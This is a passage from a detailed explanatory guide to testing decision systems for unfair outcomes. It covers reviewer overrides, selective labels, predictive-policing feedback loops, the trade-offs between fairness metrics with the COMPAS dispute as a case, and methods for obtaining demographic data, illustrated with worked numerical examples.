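Bias introduced through overrides shows up as a difference in override rates between people with the same score. Once an analyst finds one, the next step is to repeat the comparison within each reviewer's cases. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference came from variation between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Training individual judges to treat their own defendants alike would therefore have done little to reduce the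 statewide gap.

Overrides can also narrow a gap. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculated what would have happened if decisions had followed the score alone.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
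|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workers reduced the algorithm's disparity. This is true relative to an automatic policy that the county never adopted, but almost nothing changed relative to the workers' own earlier decisions. The accuracy comparison also depended heavily on data preparation. In an earlier analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it. After the county supplied new data, the score was 2 points less accurate than the workers, though the finding about the disparity held.

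*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) likewise found no apparent racial difference in child welfare workers' willingness to follow a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children, in which child protection teams had access to a risk score for some families but not others. When teams lacked the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, but when they had it, the rates were similar. Only 170 of the children were Black, so these estimates are very imprecise.

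Research on courts is also inconclusive. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports frequent overrides. It also describes a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but few high-quality studies. An organisation can't assume that its reviewers will either correct a system's bias or add to it, so it has to measure what they do.

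Other steps between the score and the decision can also produce a gap. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied a tool that helps Allegheny County allocate housing to homeless people. Scores were similar across racial groups, and decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, but they found no corresponding fall in racial gaps in who received housing services. They attribute this to a questionnaire that replaced the tool when a person's data were poor, and to eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness and military service. To find causes like these, an analyst has to follow cases through every step, including the fallback for poor data.

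### Outcomes seen only for people selected

A decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome, as with the welfare office's unflagged applications. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group would repay. The lender accepts 40 of these 50 in one group and 20 in the other, so the true positive rates are 80% and 40%. But the lender learns about repayment only from people it accepted, so the measured rate is 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap in true positive rates measured this way is always zero. It also shows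 that for other measures, such as accuracy, a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants.

Filling in rejected applicants' missing repayment outcomes with predictions can create a false gap between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in each group's estimated ability to repay equals the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error for its rejected applicants. If the predictions are 10 points too low for rejected applicants in both groups, and the lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the estimates are 6 and 2 points too low. Two groups with the same ability to repay would then appear to differ by 4 points.

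A more cautious analyst can calculate the range of possible true positive rates. If a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 54 repay, anywhere from none to all of the 40 rejected applicants might have repaid, so the true positive rate lies between 57% and 100%. If the other group's range overlaps with this one, the analyst cannot tell from the records which group fares worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a formal version of this method, which checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make it impossible to improve either the current algorithm's accuracy or its fairness without worsening the other.

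The trace is easy to see because the outcome field is empty after one kind of decision. Which mistakes go unrecorded depends on how the system is used. As McKay points out, lenders and judges see their mistakes only after a lenient decision. The welfare office checks only the people it flags, so it misses its mistakes about everyone else.

The test is to collect outcomes from a random sample of the cases whose outcomes are normally hidden, like the tenth of unflagged applications in the office's requirement. A lender would have to grant some loans that it would normally refuse, which costs money and may leave borrowers with debts they cannot repay. The way lending and bail work is enough to show that selective outcomes exist in live systems, but the size of their effect is usually unknown.

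### Feedback loops

The problem grows when an organisation updates its system with the outcomes that its own decisions revealed. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one colour for each of two districts in a city. Each day the police draw a ball and patrol the district of that colour. They put the ball back and add another of the same colour for each crime they discover. In this model, the fair result is for each district to receive patrols in proportion to its crime.

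The simulations used data from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day. In proportion to these rates, 56.7% of patrols should go to the first district. The table shows a simplified version with 1,000 patrols in each round. The first round allocates patrols according to the historical records, and each later round according to the incidents discovered in the round before.

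| Round | Patrols, first district | Patrols, second district | Crimes discovered, first | Crimes discovered, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 616 | 384 | 2,273 | 1,083 |
| 2 | 677 | 323 | 2,498 | 911 |
| 3 | 733 | 267 | 2,705 | 753 |
| 4 | 782 | 218 | 2,886 | 615 |
| 5 | 824 | 176 | 3,041 | 496 |

Crime rates never change in this example, yet the first district's share of discoveries rises from 68% to 86%, and the records seem to confirm each decision to send more patrols there. In Ensign and colleagues' own simulations, where each older ball has a 1% chance of being removed per round, the first district ends up with all the patrols. They prove that even a small difference in crime rates is enough to cause this kind of outcome. With rates of 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second district. If the rates are identical, the long-run split depends on chance and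 the starting counts, so the police never learn that the districts are alike.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. If these reports and the crimes police discover count equally, the researchers' formula puts the first district's share at about 60%, much closer to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate.

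To detect a loop, an analyst divides discoveries by the number of checks. In every round of the table, the police find 3.69 crimes per patrol in the first district and 2.82 in the second. If totals diverge while the yield per check stays constant, that suggests a loop, because a real rise in crime would increase the yield. Ensign and colleagues propose a repair based on the same principle. If police spend 90% of their time in a district, the operator discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and updates the system with the rest. In the simulations, this brought the patrols back to about the correct shares. For the welfare office, the comparable figure is errors per 100 randomly chosen checks, since the yield among flagged applications also depends on how well the system selects them.

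Both the test and the repair assume that patrols discover crime at its true rate. If officers record behaviour in one district that they overlook in another, the yield per patrol is biased in the same way. The evidence for the loop is also limited. Ensign and colleagues simulated the commercial system PredPol with Oakland data and found that its predictions did not settle at the true crime rates, but they did not observe a police force using it.

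*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes five types of feedback loop, depending on whether a decision affects who enters the data, the people themselves, their recorded features, their outcomes or the next model. Pagan (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, found that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, so finding a loop does not by itself show which group it harms.

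### Predictions that change what they predict

Many organisations predict a bad outcome to prevent it. If they succeed, the outcome changes and the prediction looks wrong. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that it can make a model fail a fairness criterion it satisfied in training, even if the population stays the same.

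A hypothetical hospital offers extra care to patients whom a model flags as likely to need admission. In each of two groups of 100 patients, 20 would need admission without extra care. The model flags 24 patients per group, including 16 of those 20. The extra care prevents 8 of the 16 admissions in the first group but none in the second, because patients in that group have no transport to the clinic.

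| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% |
| Flagged patients later admitted | 8 | 16 |
| Unflagged patients later admitted | 4 | 4 |
| Measured true positive rate | 8 of 12 = 67% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Measured false positive rate | 16 of 88 = 18% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

The model appears to perform worse for the first group, even though it helped that group. The real inequality is in the second group's access to care. Retraining the model on these outcomes would make it rate sick patients in the first group as low-risk.

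In this case, selection rates stay steady while error rates and the share of flags that are correct change, because the relation between patients' features and their outcomes has changed, which statisticians call concept shift. In a base-rate shift, by contrast, selection rates change and error rates stay steady. Concept shift can also have other causes, such as a new drug, so the pattern alone does not prove that the predictions are responsible.

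Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging fairness by counterfactual outcomes, here what would have happened to each patient without extra care. A shadow run before release can show these outcomes if patients receive no extra care during that time. After release, the hospital could withhold the offer from a few patients chosen at random, but this may be unethical if the care works. It could instead estimate the missing outcomes from its records, but only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to offer care and the patient's health.

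Mishler and Dalmasso support their argument with proofs and simulations, and Grimon and Mills's trial offers some evidence from live use. Children whose cases were handled with access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although a difference this large could still be chance (p = 0.068). The score itself predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The trial found no effect on removals, but it was too small to rule one out. It therefore suggests that using a score can change children's lives, but it doesn't show that using this one changed the outcome it predicts.

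### An order for the checks

Since several causes can act at once, the cheapest comparisons should come first. An analyst who finds a new gap can work through these steps:

1. Run stored cases from the baseline period through the current system. If their scores differ from the old ones, someone has changed the software or the model, possibly an outside supplier.
2. Apply the old threshold to current scores.
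3. Compare the system's flags with the final decisions, for people with equal scores and then within each reviewer's cases.
4. Recalculate the groups' rates with the baseline mix of applicants.
5. Collect outcomes from a random sample that includes people the system did not select, and compare base rates, error rates and the yield per check with the baseline.

The first four steps use data the office already holds and can take only days. The fifth takes months if outcomes are slow to appear, so the random sample should begin at release, before anyone has found a gap to explain.

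## Choosing the fairness metrics

The welfare office's requirement limits the gap in false positive rates. The same flags might have passed a test based on another metric. Suppose the office compares 1,000 younger applicants with 1,000 older ones, and specialists check every application. They find errors in 40% of the younger group's applications and 20% of the older group's.

| | Younger | Older |
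|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an error (TP) | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, correct (FP) | 200 | 100 |
| Not flagged, with an error (FN) | 100 | 50 |
| Not flagged, correct (TN) | 400 | 700 |

The common group metrics are all fractions of these counts, with n as the size of the group.

| Metric | Formula | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 50% | 25% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% |
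| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share | FP / n | 20% | 10% |

The system finds errors equally well in both age groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But it flags younger people twice as often, and a younger person with a correct application is 2.7 times as likely to face a needless check. Depending on the metric, an auditor could therefore write a favourable or a highly critical report about the same flags.

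### Selection rates

The selection-rate difference is one group's rate minus the other's, here 25 percentage points. A difference of zero is called demographic parity or statistical parity. The principle is that a benefit or burden should reach each group in equal proportion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. Calculating the difference doesn't require outcome data, so the office can do it on the first day.

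The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact in employment. The rule assumes that being selected is favourable. Because a welfare flag is unfavourable, the tester should compare the shares left unflagged, which are 50% for younger applicants and 75% for older ones. The ratio is 0.67, to the disadvantage of younger applicants. Dividing the flag rates instead would give 0.5 and make older applicants appear disadvantaged. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* likewise treats selection as the adverse outcome for models that predict loan defaults. It also accepts a selection-rate difference below 0.1, but only as a research convention.

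The impact ratio can hide a large disparity when nearly everyone gets the good result. If a system leaves 90% of one group and 98% of another unflagged, the impact ratio is 0.92, although the system flags the first group five times as often.

The rule's legal standing is uncertain. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the US Justice Department considers the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's current approach to unequal effects unconstitutional, but its opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place.

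Selection rates don't measure whether the system selected the right people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could achieve demographic parity while accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another. A perfect system would fail demographic parity because it would flag 40% of younger and 20% of older applicants.

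Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment that cancels out. A model might lower women's scores for part-time work and raise them by the same amount for another feature. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes detecting this by training a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to their scores. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model counts as treating the groups differently. This standard is strict, because a legitimate feature that is more common in one group could also make the predictions better than chance.

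### Error rates

In symbols, equalised odds (equal true and false positive rates in every group) is:

P(flag | outcome = y, group A) = P(flag | outcome = y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The principle is that people in the same true situation should have the same chance of being flagged. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the favourable outcome. In their lending example, these are the people who would repay, so the lender equalises true positive rates. For the welfare office, they are the people whose applications are correct, so the office equalises false positive rates. A team that copies a metric from another field without checking what "positive" means may protect the wrong people.

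Incomplete records, like those of men's errors in the earlier example, can distort both rates.

The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong. The share that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV), and when PPVs are equal across groups, this is called predictive parity. It reflects the principle that a flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone who receives one. The false discovery rate counts only people who were flagged, which is why it can be 40% for both groups above even though their false positive rates are far apart.

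The false positive share measures the effect on a community as a whole, as the proportion of all its members whom the system wrongly flags. Amsterdam used it in its welfare pilot. It can hide a severe problem in a group with few correct applications. For example, if 80% of a group's applications are incorrect and the false positive rate is 50%, the share is 10%. A group with 20% incorrect applications and a false positive rate of 12.5% has the same share, but honest applicants in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged.

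### Calibration

Calibration within groups applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold:

P(outcome | score = s, group) = s, for every score and every group

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration within groups matters for fairness. If a score of 30% meant a risk of 20% in one group and 40% in another, a decision-maker would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

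Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. As Chouldechova notes, the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. If most flagged people in one group score 90% and most in the other score 55%, the PPVs will differ even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

A calibrated score can also fail to distinguish between applicants in the same group. Suppose the office gave every younger applicant a score of 40% and every older applicant 20%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 30% would flag all the younger applicants and none of the older ones. A tester who relies on calibration should therefore also check that scores separate correct from incorrect applications within each group.

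### Individual and counterfactual fairness

All the metrics so far use only the prediction, the outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics oblivious, and prove that they cannot distinguish between some situations in which a score depends on group membership for quite different reasons. Two other definitions use information from the individual's file.

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment. With d(x, x′) as a measure of how much two people differ for the task at hand, one version is:

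|P(flag | x) − P(flag | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

It is difficult to choose d, the measure of how similar two applicants are. The office must decide, for example, whether two applicants with the same income are similar if one is self-employed. If it counts a proxy for sex as a relevant difference, the system can satisfy the formula and still disadvantage women.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's chance of a flag would have been the same had they belonged to another group:

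P(flag if in group B | file x, group A) = P(flag | file x, group A)

Counterfactual fairness is the principle that group membership should not cause the decision. To test it, an analyst needs a causal model of what else in a person's file would have been different if they had belonged to another group, such as a woman's work history if she had been a man. Nobody can observe that directly. A simpler test changes only the field for sex and runs the file again, which detects direct use of the field but misses proxies. Neither test shows whether the system's mistakes fall mainly on one group, so both are better used alongside group metrics than in place of them.

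### Why the metrics conflict

The flags in the example had equal true positive rates and equal PPVs. Because the base rates differed, the false positive rates could not also be equal.

In a group of n people with base rate p, the system correctly flags n × p × TPR people. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones; at a PPV of 60%, that is two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the n × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

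FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova derived this relation to explain a dispute over risk scores in American courts. The relation gives 33.3% for younger applicants (0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75) and 12.5% for older applicants (0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75), and only the first factor differs between the two groups.

The office could equalise these rates in several ways, each with its own cost:

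- It could cut the wrong flags on younger applicants from 200 to 75 while finding as many errors. This needs a more accurate model, and 80% of their flags would then be right, against 60% for older applicants.
- It could wrongly flag 267 older applicants where it now flags 100. The false positive rates would match at 33.3%, nobody would be better off, and only 36% of older applicants' flags would be right.
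- If it equalised selection rates instead, at 25%, it could flag only 250 younger applicants. Even if every one of those flags were right, it would find at most 62.5% of their errors, compared with 75% for older applicants.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They combine calibration within groups with two balance conditions, which require people with the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and people without it to do so too. If these two averages are x and y, and p is a group's base rate, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, because calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. With base rates of 40% and 20%, the equation holds for both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. The three conditions can also be met together if the base rates are equal.

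The second exception applied to the office's first sample, where women and men both had a base rate of 20%. The impossibility results therefore did not rule out equal treatment on every metric above. A supplier who cites those results should first show that the base rates differ.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the debate back to educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It proves that when base rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these three conditions: the scores have the same distribution in both groups, they have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and each score means the same thing in both groups. For a system that flags people, the conflict between the first two conditions is easy to check. If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are each the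 same in both groups, selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the system flags people with and without errors equally often.

Their main theorem shows that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even with equal base rates. The violated criterion may be trivial, however, because the theorem counts any remaining difference between the groups' data. The theorem is a good reason to refuse the label "certified fair", but it does little to justify ending tests for specific harms.

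### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. The table uses counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. "High risk" here means a score of 5 or more.

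| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that it satisfied predictive parity, and other critics of the report showed that the tool was well calibrated by race. ProPublica replied that the tool looked very different from the perspective of defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals".

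Both sides' figures were broadly right. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the high-risk threshold too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in error rates at a higher threshold. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the PPVs but had little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so the error rates behind ProPublica's accusation are more reliable than the base rates and PPVs in the table.

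Chouldechova describes the gap in error rates as a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates. The different base rates made some gap unavoidable, but the formula shows that they account for only part of this one. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times that for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the different base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV.

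The defence also depends on how reoffending is measured. ProPublica counted new arrests, so any racial bias in whom the police arrest distorts both the base rates and the apparent predictive parity. Although the scores were calibrated by race, they were not calibrated by sex. Among defendants with scores of 8 to 10, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who read those scores the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk.

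### How large the conflict is in practice

Exact equality is a strict requirement that few owners need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs to differ by up to 5 percentage points. They found many combinations of values that meet all three limits when base rates are less than 20 points apart. The metrics conflicted less when base rates were near 50%, when the system's flags were more reliable, and when the system selected fewer people.

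They also looked for solutions in five real data sets, covering 16 prediction tasks. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, with base rates of 40% among rural and 28% among urban students, solutions existed if the system selected between 5% and 90% of students. For the German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, they found none. The searches used the true outcomes to choose whom to select. Even where a search found a fair selection, a developer who has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find it.

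*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites evidence of this kind to argue that impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs. Whether they do for a particular system can be calculated. If younger and older applicants have equal true positive rates and equal PPVs, the gap in their false positive rates is 0.417 × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR. At a TPR of 75%, the gap falls to 5 points only if 86% of flags are right. To keep the gap that small with a PPV of 60%, the system can find no more than 18% of the errors. Letting all three metrics differ within the tolerance makes the requirements easier to meet. For example, PPVs of 82% and 77% with TPRs of 70% and 75% give false positive rates of 10.2% and 5.6%, although achieving this would still take a much better system than the office has.

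### Who bears the cost of each error

When the conflict remains, the owner has to decide which inequality does the most harm. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) derives metrics from the harm a decision does to the person it concerns. Equalising the groups' average harm leads to demographic parity if every rejection is equally harmful, and to a variant of equal opportunity if rejection harms only people who would have had a good outcome.

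The same reasoning applies to the welfare office. Suppose the harm is a needless check on an honest applicant. The average harm per honest applicant is then proportional to the false positive rate, and the average harm per group member is proportional to the false positive share. If every check is humiliating, even a justified one, the selection rate is the better measure.

The paper also distinguishes equalising the harm to each group from minimising the harm to the worst-off group, which it calls Rawlsian fairness after the philosopher John Rawls. Wrongly flagging 267 older applicants would equalise the harm without reducing it for the worst-off group. The office's requirement covers both aims by limiting the gap between the groups and setting a ceiling of 10% for either group.

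Chouldechova considers how false positives affect sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between non-reoffenders in two groups is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, a label that added ten months would give Black non-reoffenders an average of 2.1 months more than white non-reoffenders. She also notes that some courts use risk scores to offer support. In those courts, the mistake that harms the defendant is a missed case, so the false negative rate becomes the natural choice.

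This method settles the choice only when one group of people clearly bears most of the harm. Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal justice a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Future victims bear much of the harm from false negatives, while defendants bear the harm from false positives. Someone has to decide how to weigh these harms, because no metric can settle that, and the owner should record who made the decision.

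### Combined groups

A system can pass a fairness test by sex and another by age while still treating people with particular combinations of sex and age unfairly. Suppose the four groups below have equal numbers of correct applications.

| False positive rate | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Older | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| All ages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

This system would meet the office's limits for sex and for age, although younger women face three times as many needless checks as younger men. A useful summary is the worst-group gap, which is the highest rate in any combined group minus the lowest. Here it is 10 points. The tester should report it with the highest rate and the number of people behind each figure, because the gap alone does not show whom the system harms.

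Combining characteristics makes the conflict between metrics worse. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest difference in base rates between combined groups is at least as great as the difference between the original groups. Combining characteristics also makes the groups smaller. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands produce 48 combinations, and Ferrara warns that many apparent violations in such groups are noise. The office should name in advance the few combinations where it has reason to expect harm, and search the rest only for questions to investigate.

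### A procedure for choosing

1. Choose one primary metric that tracks the main harm, among the people who can suffer it. This metric decides whether the system passes.
2. Add two or three guard metrics for harms that a repair of the primary metric could cause or conceal. At least one should need no outcomes, so that it works from the first day.
3. Report the measures of the system's objective beside them. A system that flags nobody has no gap in false positive rates.
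4. Put the expected base rates into the formula and check that all the limits can hold together.
5. List the combined groups to which the primary metric applies.
6. Set the tolerance together with the number of checks the organisation can afford. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) recommends designing the metric, tolerance and sampling budget jointly, because a gap close to the tolerance is hard to classify from a limited sample.

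For the welfare office, the result might look like this, again with illustrative limits.

| Role | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | False positive rate | Gap of 3 points; at most 10% in any group |
| Guard | Selection rate | Investigate a gap above 10 points |
| Guard | True positive rate | At least 65% in every group |
| Guard | PPV | At least 50% in every group |
| Objective | Applications flagged | At most 25 in 100 |
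| Objective | Flags that are right | At least half |
| Objective | Errors found | At least three quarters |

The guards on true positive rate and PPV are minimum values for each group, because limits on the gaps between groups might be impossible to meet. If the office brought both age groups' false positive rates to 10% and still found 75% of errors, the PPVs would be 83% and 65%. A 3-point limit on the PPV gap would then fail a system that met the requirement for the primary metric.

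Step 4 also shows a problem with the objective. The limit of 25 flags per 100 applications was set when the caseload had a base rate of 20%. For the 2,000 younger and older applicants, it allows 500 flags. Finding three quarters of their 600 errors requires 450 correct flags, so at most 50 could be wrong and the PPV would have to be at least 90%. The owner has to raise the limit or accept that the system will find fewer errors, and should decide before the release tests begin.

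## Collecting group data and telling a real difference from chance

The welfare office can compare women with men because its form asks for applicants' sex. To compare ethnic groups, it would need information that many organisations never collect, sometimes for legal reasons. According to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data so that malicious staff could not use it to discriminate. A tester without group data can ask people which group they belong to, look for records elsewhere or infer the groups, and each method can change the size of the measured gap.

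### Asking people

Asking an optional question is the simplest way to collect group data, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that these members differ systematically from the rest. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, the estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate.

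Missing answers distort group comparisons most when they depend on both the group and the decision. For example, if an employer surveys applicants after telling them the decision, rejected minority applicants may be less willing to reply.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 400 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Selected applicants who answer | 240 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Rejected applicants who answer | 180 (30%) | 300 (60%) |
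| Selection rate among those who answer | 57% | 50% |

The minority is 10 points behind but appears 7 points ahead. If the minority's selected and rejected applicants responded at the same low rate, its sample would shrink but its measured selection rate would still be about right.

Timing therefore matters. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report on audits of companies that supply such tools, suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. Waiting until then shows candidates that their answers cannot affect the decision, but it risks the problem in the table. One audited supplier sent its survey straight after the assessment, which is probably better if candidates don't yet know the result.

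The privacy objection is that people have to give sensitive information to the organisation that is judging them. Some may reasonably hesitate to disclose their sexual orientation, for example.

### Using records held elsewhere

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple scoring rule to choose which students to check for wrongly claiming to live away from their parents. The rule was based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. To find out how the rule affected students with a non-European migration background, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for counts from its own records.

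In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compared these counts with the rule's results for 2014. They first used a clustering program to divide students into three clusters by how the rule treated them, without using any data on origin. In the cluster with the highest rate of high-risk labels, the rate was 50%, and an estimated 41% of students had a non-European background. In the cluster with the lowest rate, the figures were 3% and 10%. A clustering program can thus suggest where to look when group data are missing, but the link to migration background came from the official counts. The Dutch government has apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

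Statistics Netherlands rounds its counts to the nearest ten and withholds results for groups of fewer than ten people. Rounding can considerably distort the rates for small groups. If the rule flagged 16 students in a group of 34, the rounded counts would be 20 and 30, and a flag rate of 47% would look like 67%. The researchers also had no individual data on origin, so they could not link a student's background to the result of a check. They could estimate how often the rule labelled each group high risk, but not how often it was wrong.

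Linked records raise a privacy objection because people supplied the information for a different purpose. The ICO considers equality-monitoring data on new recruits more accurate than inferred data, but warns that reusing the monitoring data to test a system is unlikely to comply with data protection law. The monitoring data would also leave out everyone the employer rejected.

### Trusted third parties and encryption

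Statistics Netherlands acted as a trusted third party, an outside body that holds group data and returns only totals. The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022) calls such bodies data intermediaries. In another arrangement, the third party also receives the system's outputs and carries out the fairness assessment.

Using a third party does not make the underlying data more accurate. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that its estimates depend on high response rates when disclosure is voluntary, and that sharing data with another organisation adds a security risk. Unmatched records add further error if matching fails more often for one group, for instance because its members move house more often. *Access Denied* (2025) points out that privacy measures can also reduce the quality of the data outside auditors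 receive.

LinkedIn does this without a third party. One team holds the data on race, another holds the tested system's scores and outcomes, and an encrypted calculation combines them so that only group totals become readable. The company first randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported answers, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member reported. These changes make gaps between groups look smaller. If 5% of the people in each of two equally large groups swap labels, a 10-point gap appears as 9 points.

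### Inferring group membership from name and address

The common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines how people with a given surname identify with where members of each group live:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White residents and 6 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood figure gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black. Someone with this surname in this neighbourhood therefore has a 2.4 / (0.6 + 2.4) = 80% probability of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each race, which fails when relatives live near each other.

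*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, using a version of the method that also uses first names. Of the people this version labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But it correctly labelled only 65% of all voters who reported being Black, and labelled 32% of them White.

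Such errors mix the groups. Suppose a quarter of the applicants labelled Black are White, a tenth of those labelled White are Black, and an employer selects 50% of White and 40% of Black applicants. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the measured rates are 49% for White applicants and 42.5% for Black applicants, so the measured gap is 6.5 points instead of 10.

The errors can also inflate a gap, because they depend on where people live. Using self-reported race, Xin and colleagues estimated that Black voters would pay $2.66 a month more than White voters for car insurance. Mixing alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the inferred labels raised it to $3.42. The method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area, so its labels partly measure differences between neighbourhoods. The distortion may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers assigned each voter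 an average premium for their postal area, age and sex, which gave neighbourhood an unusually strong influence.

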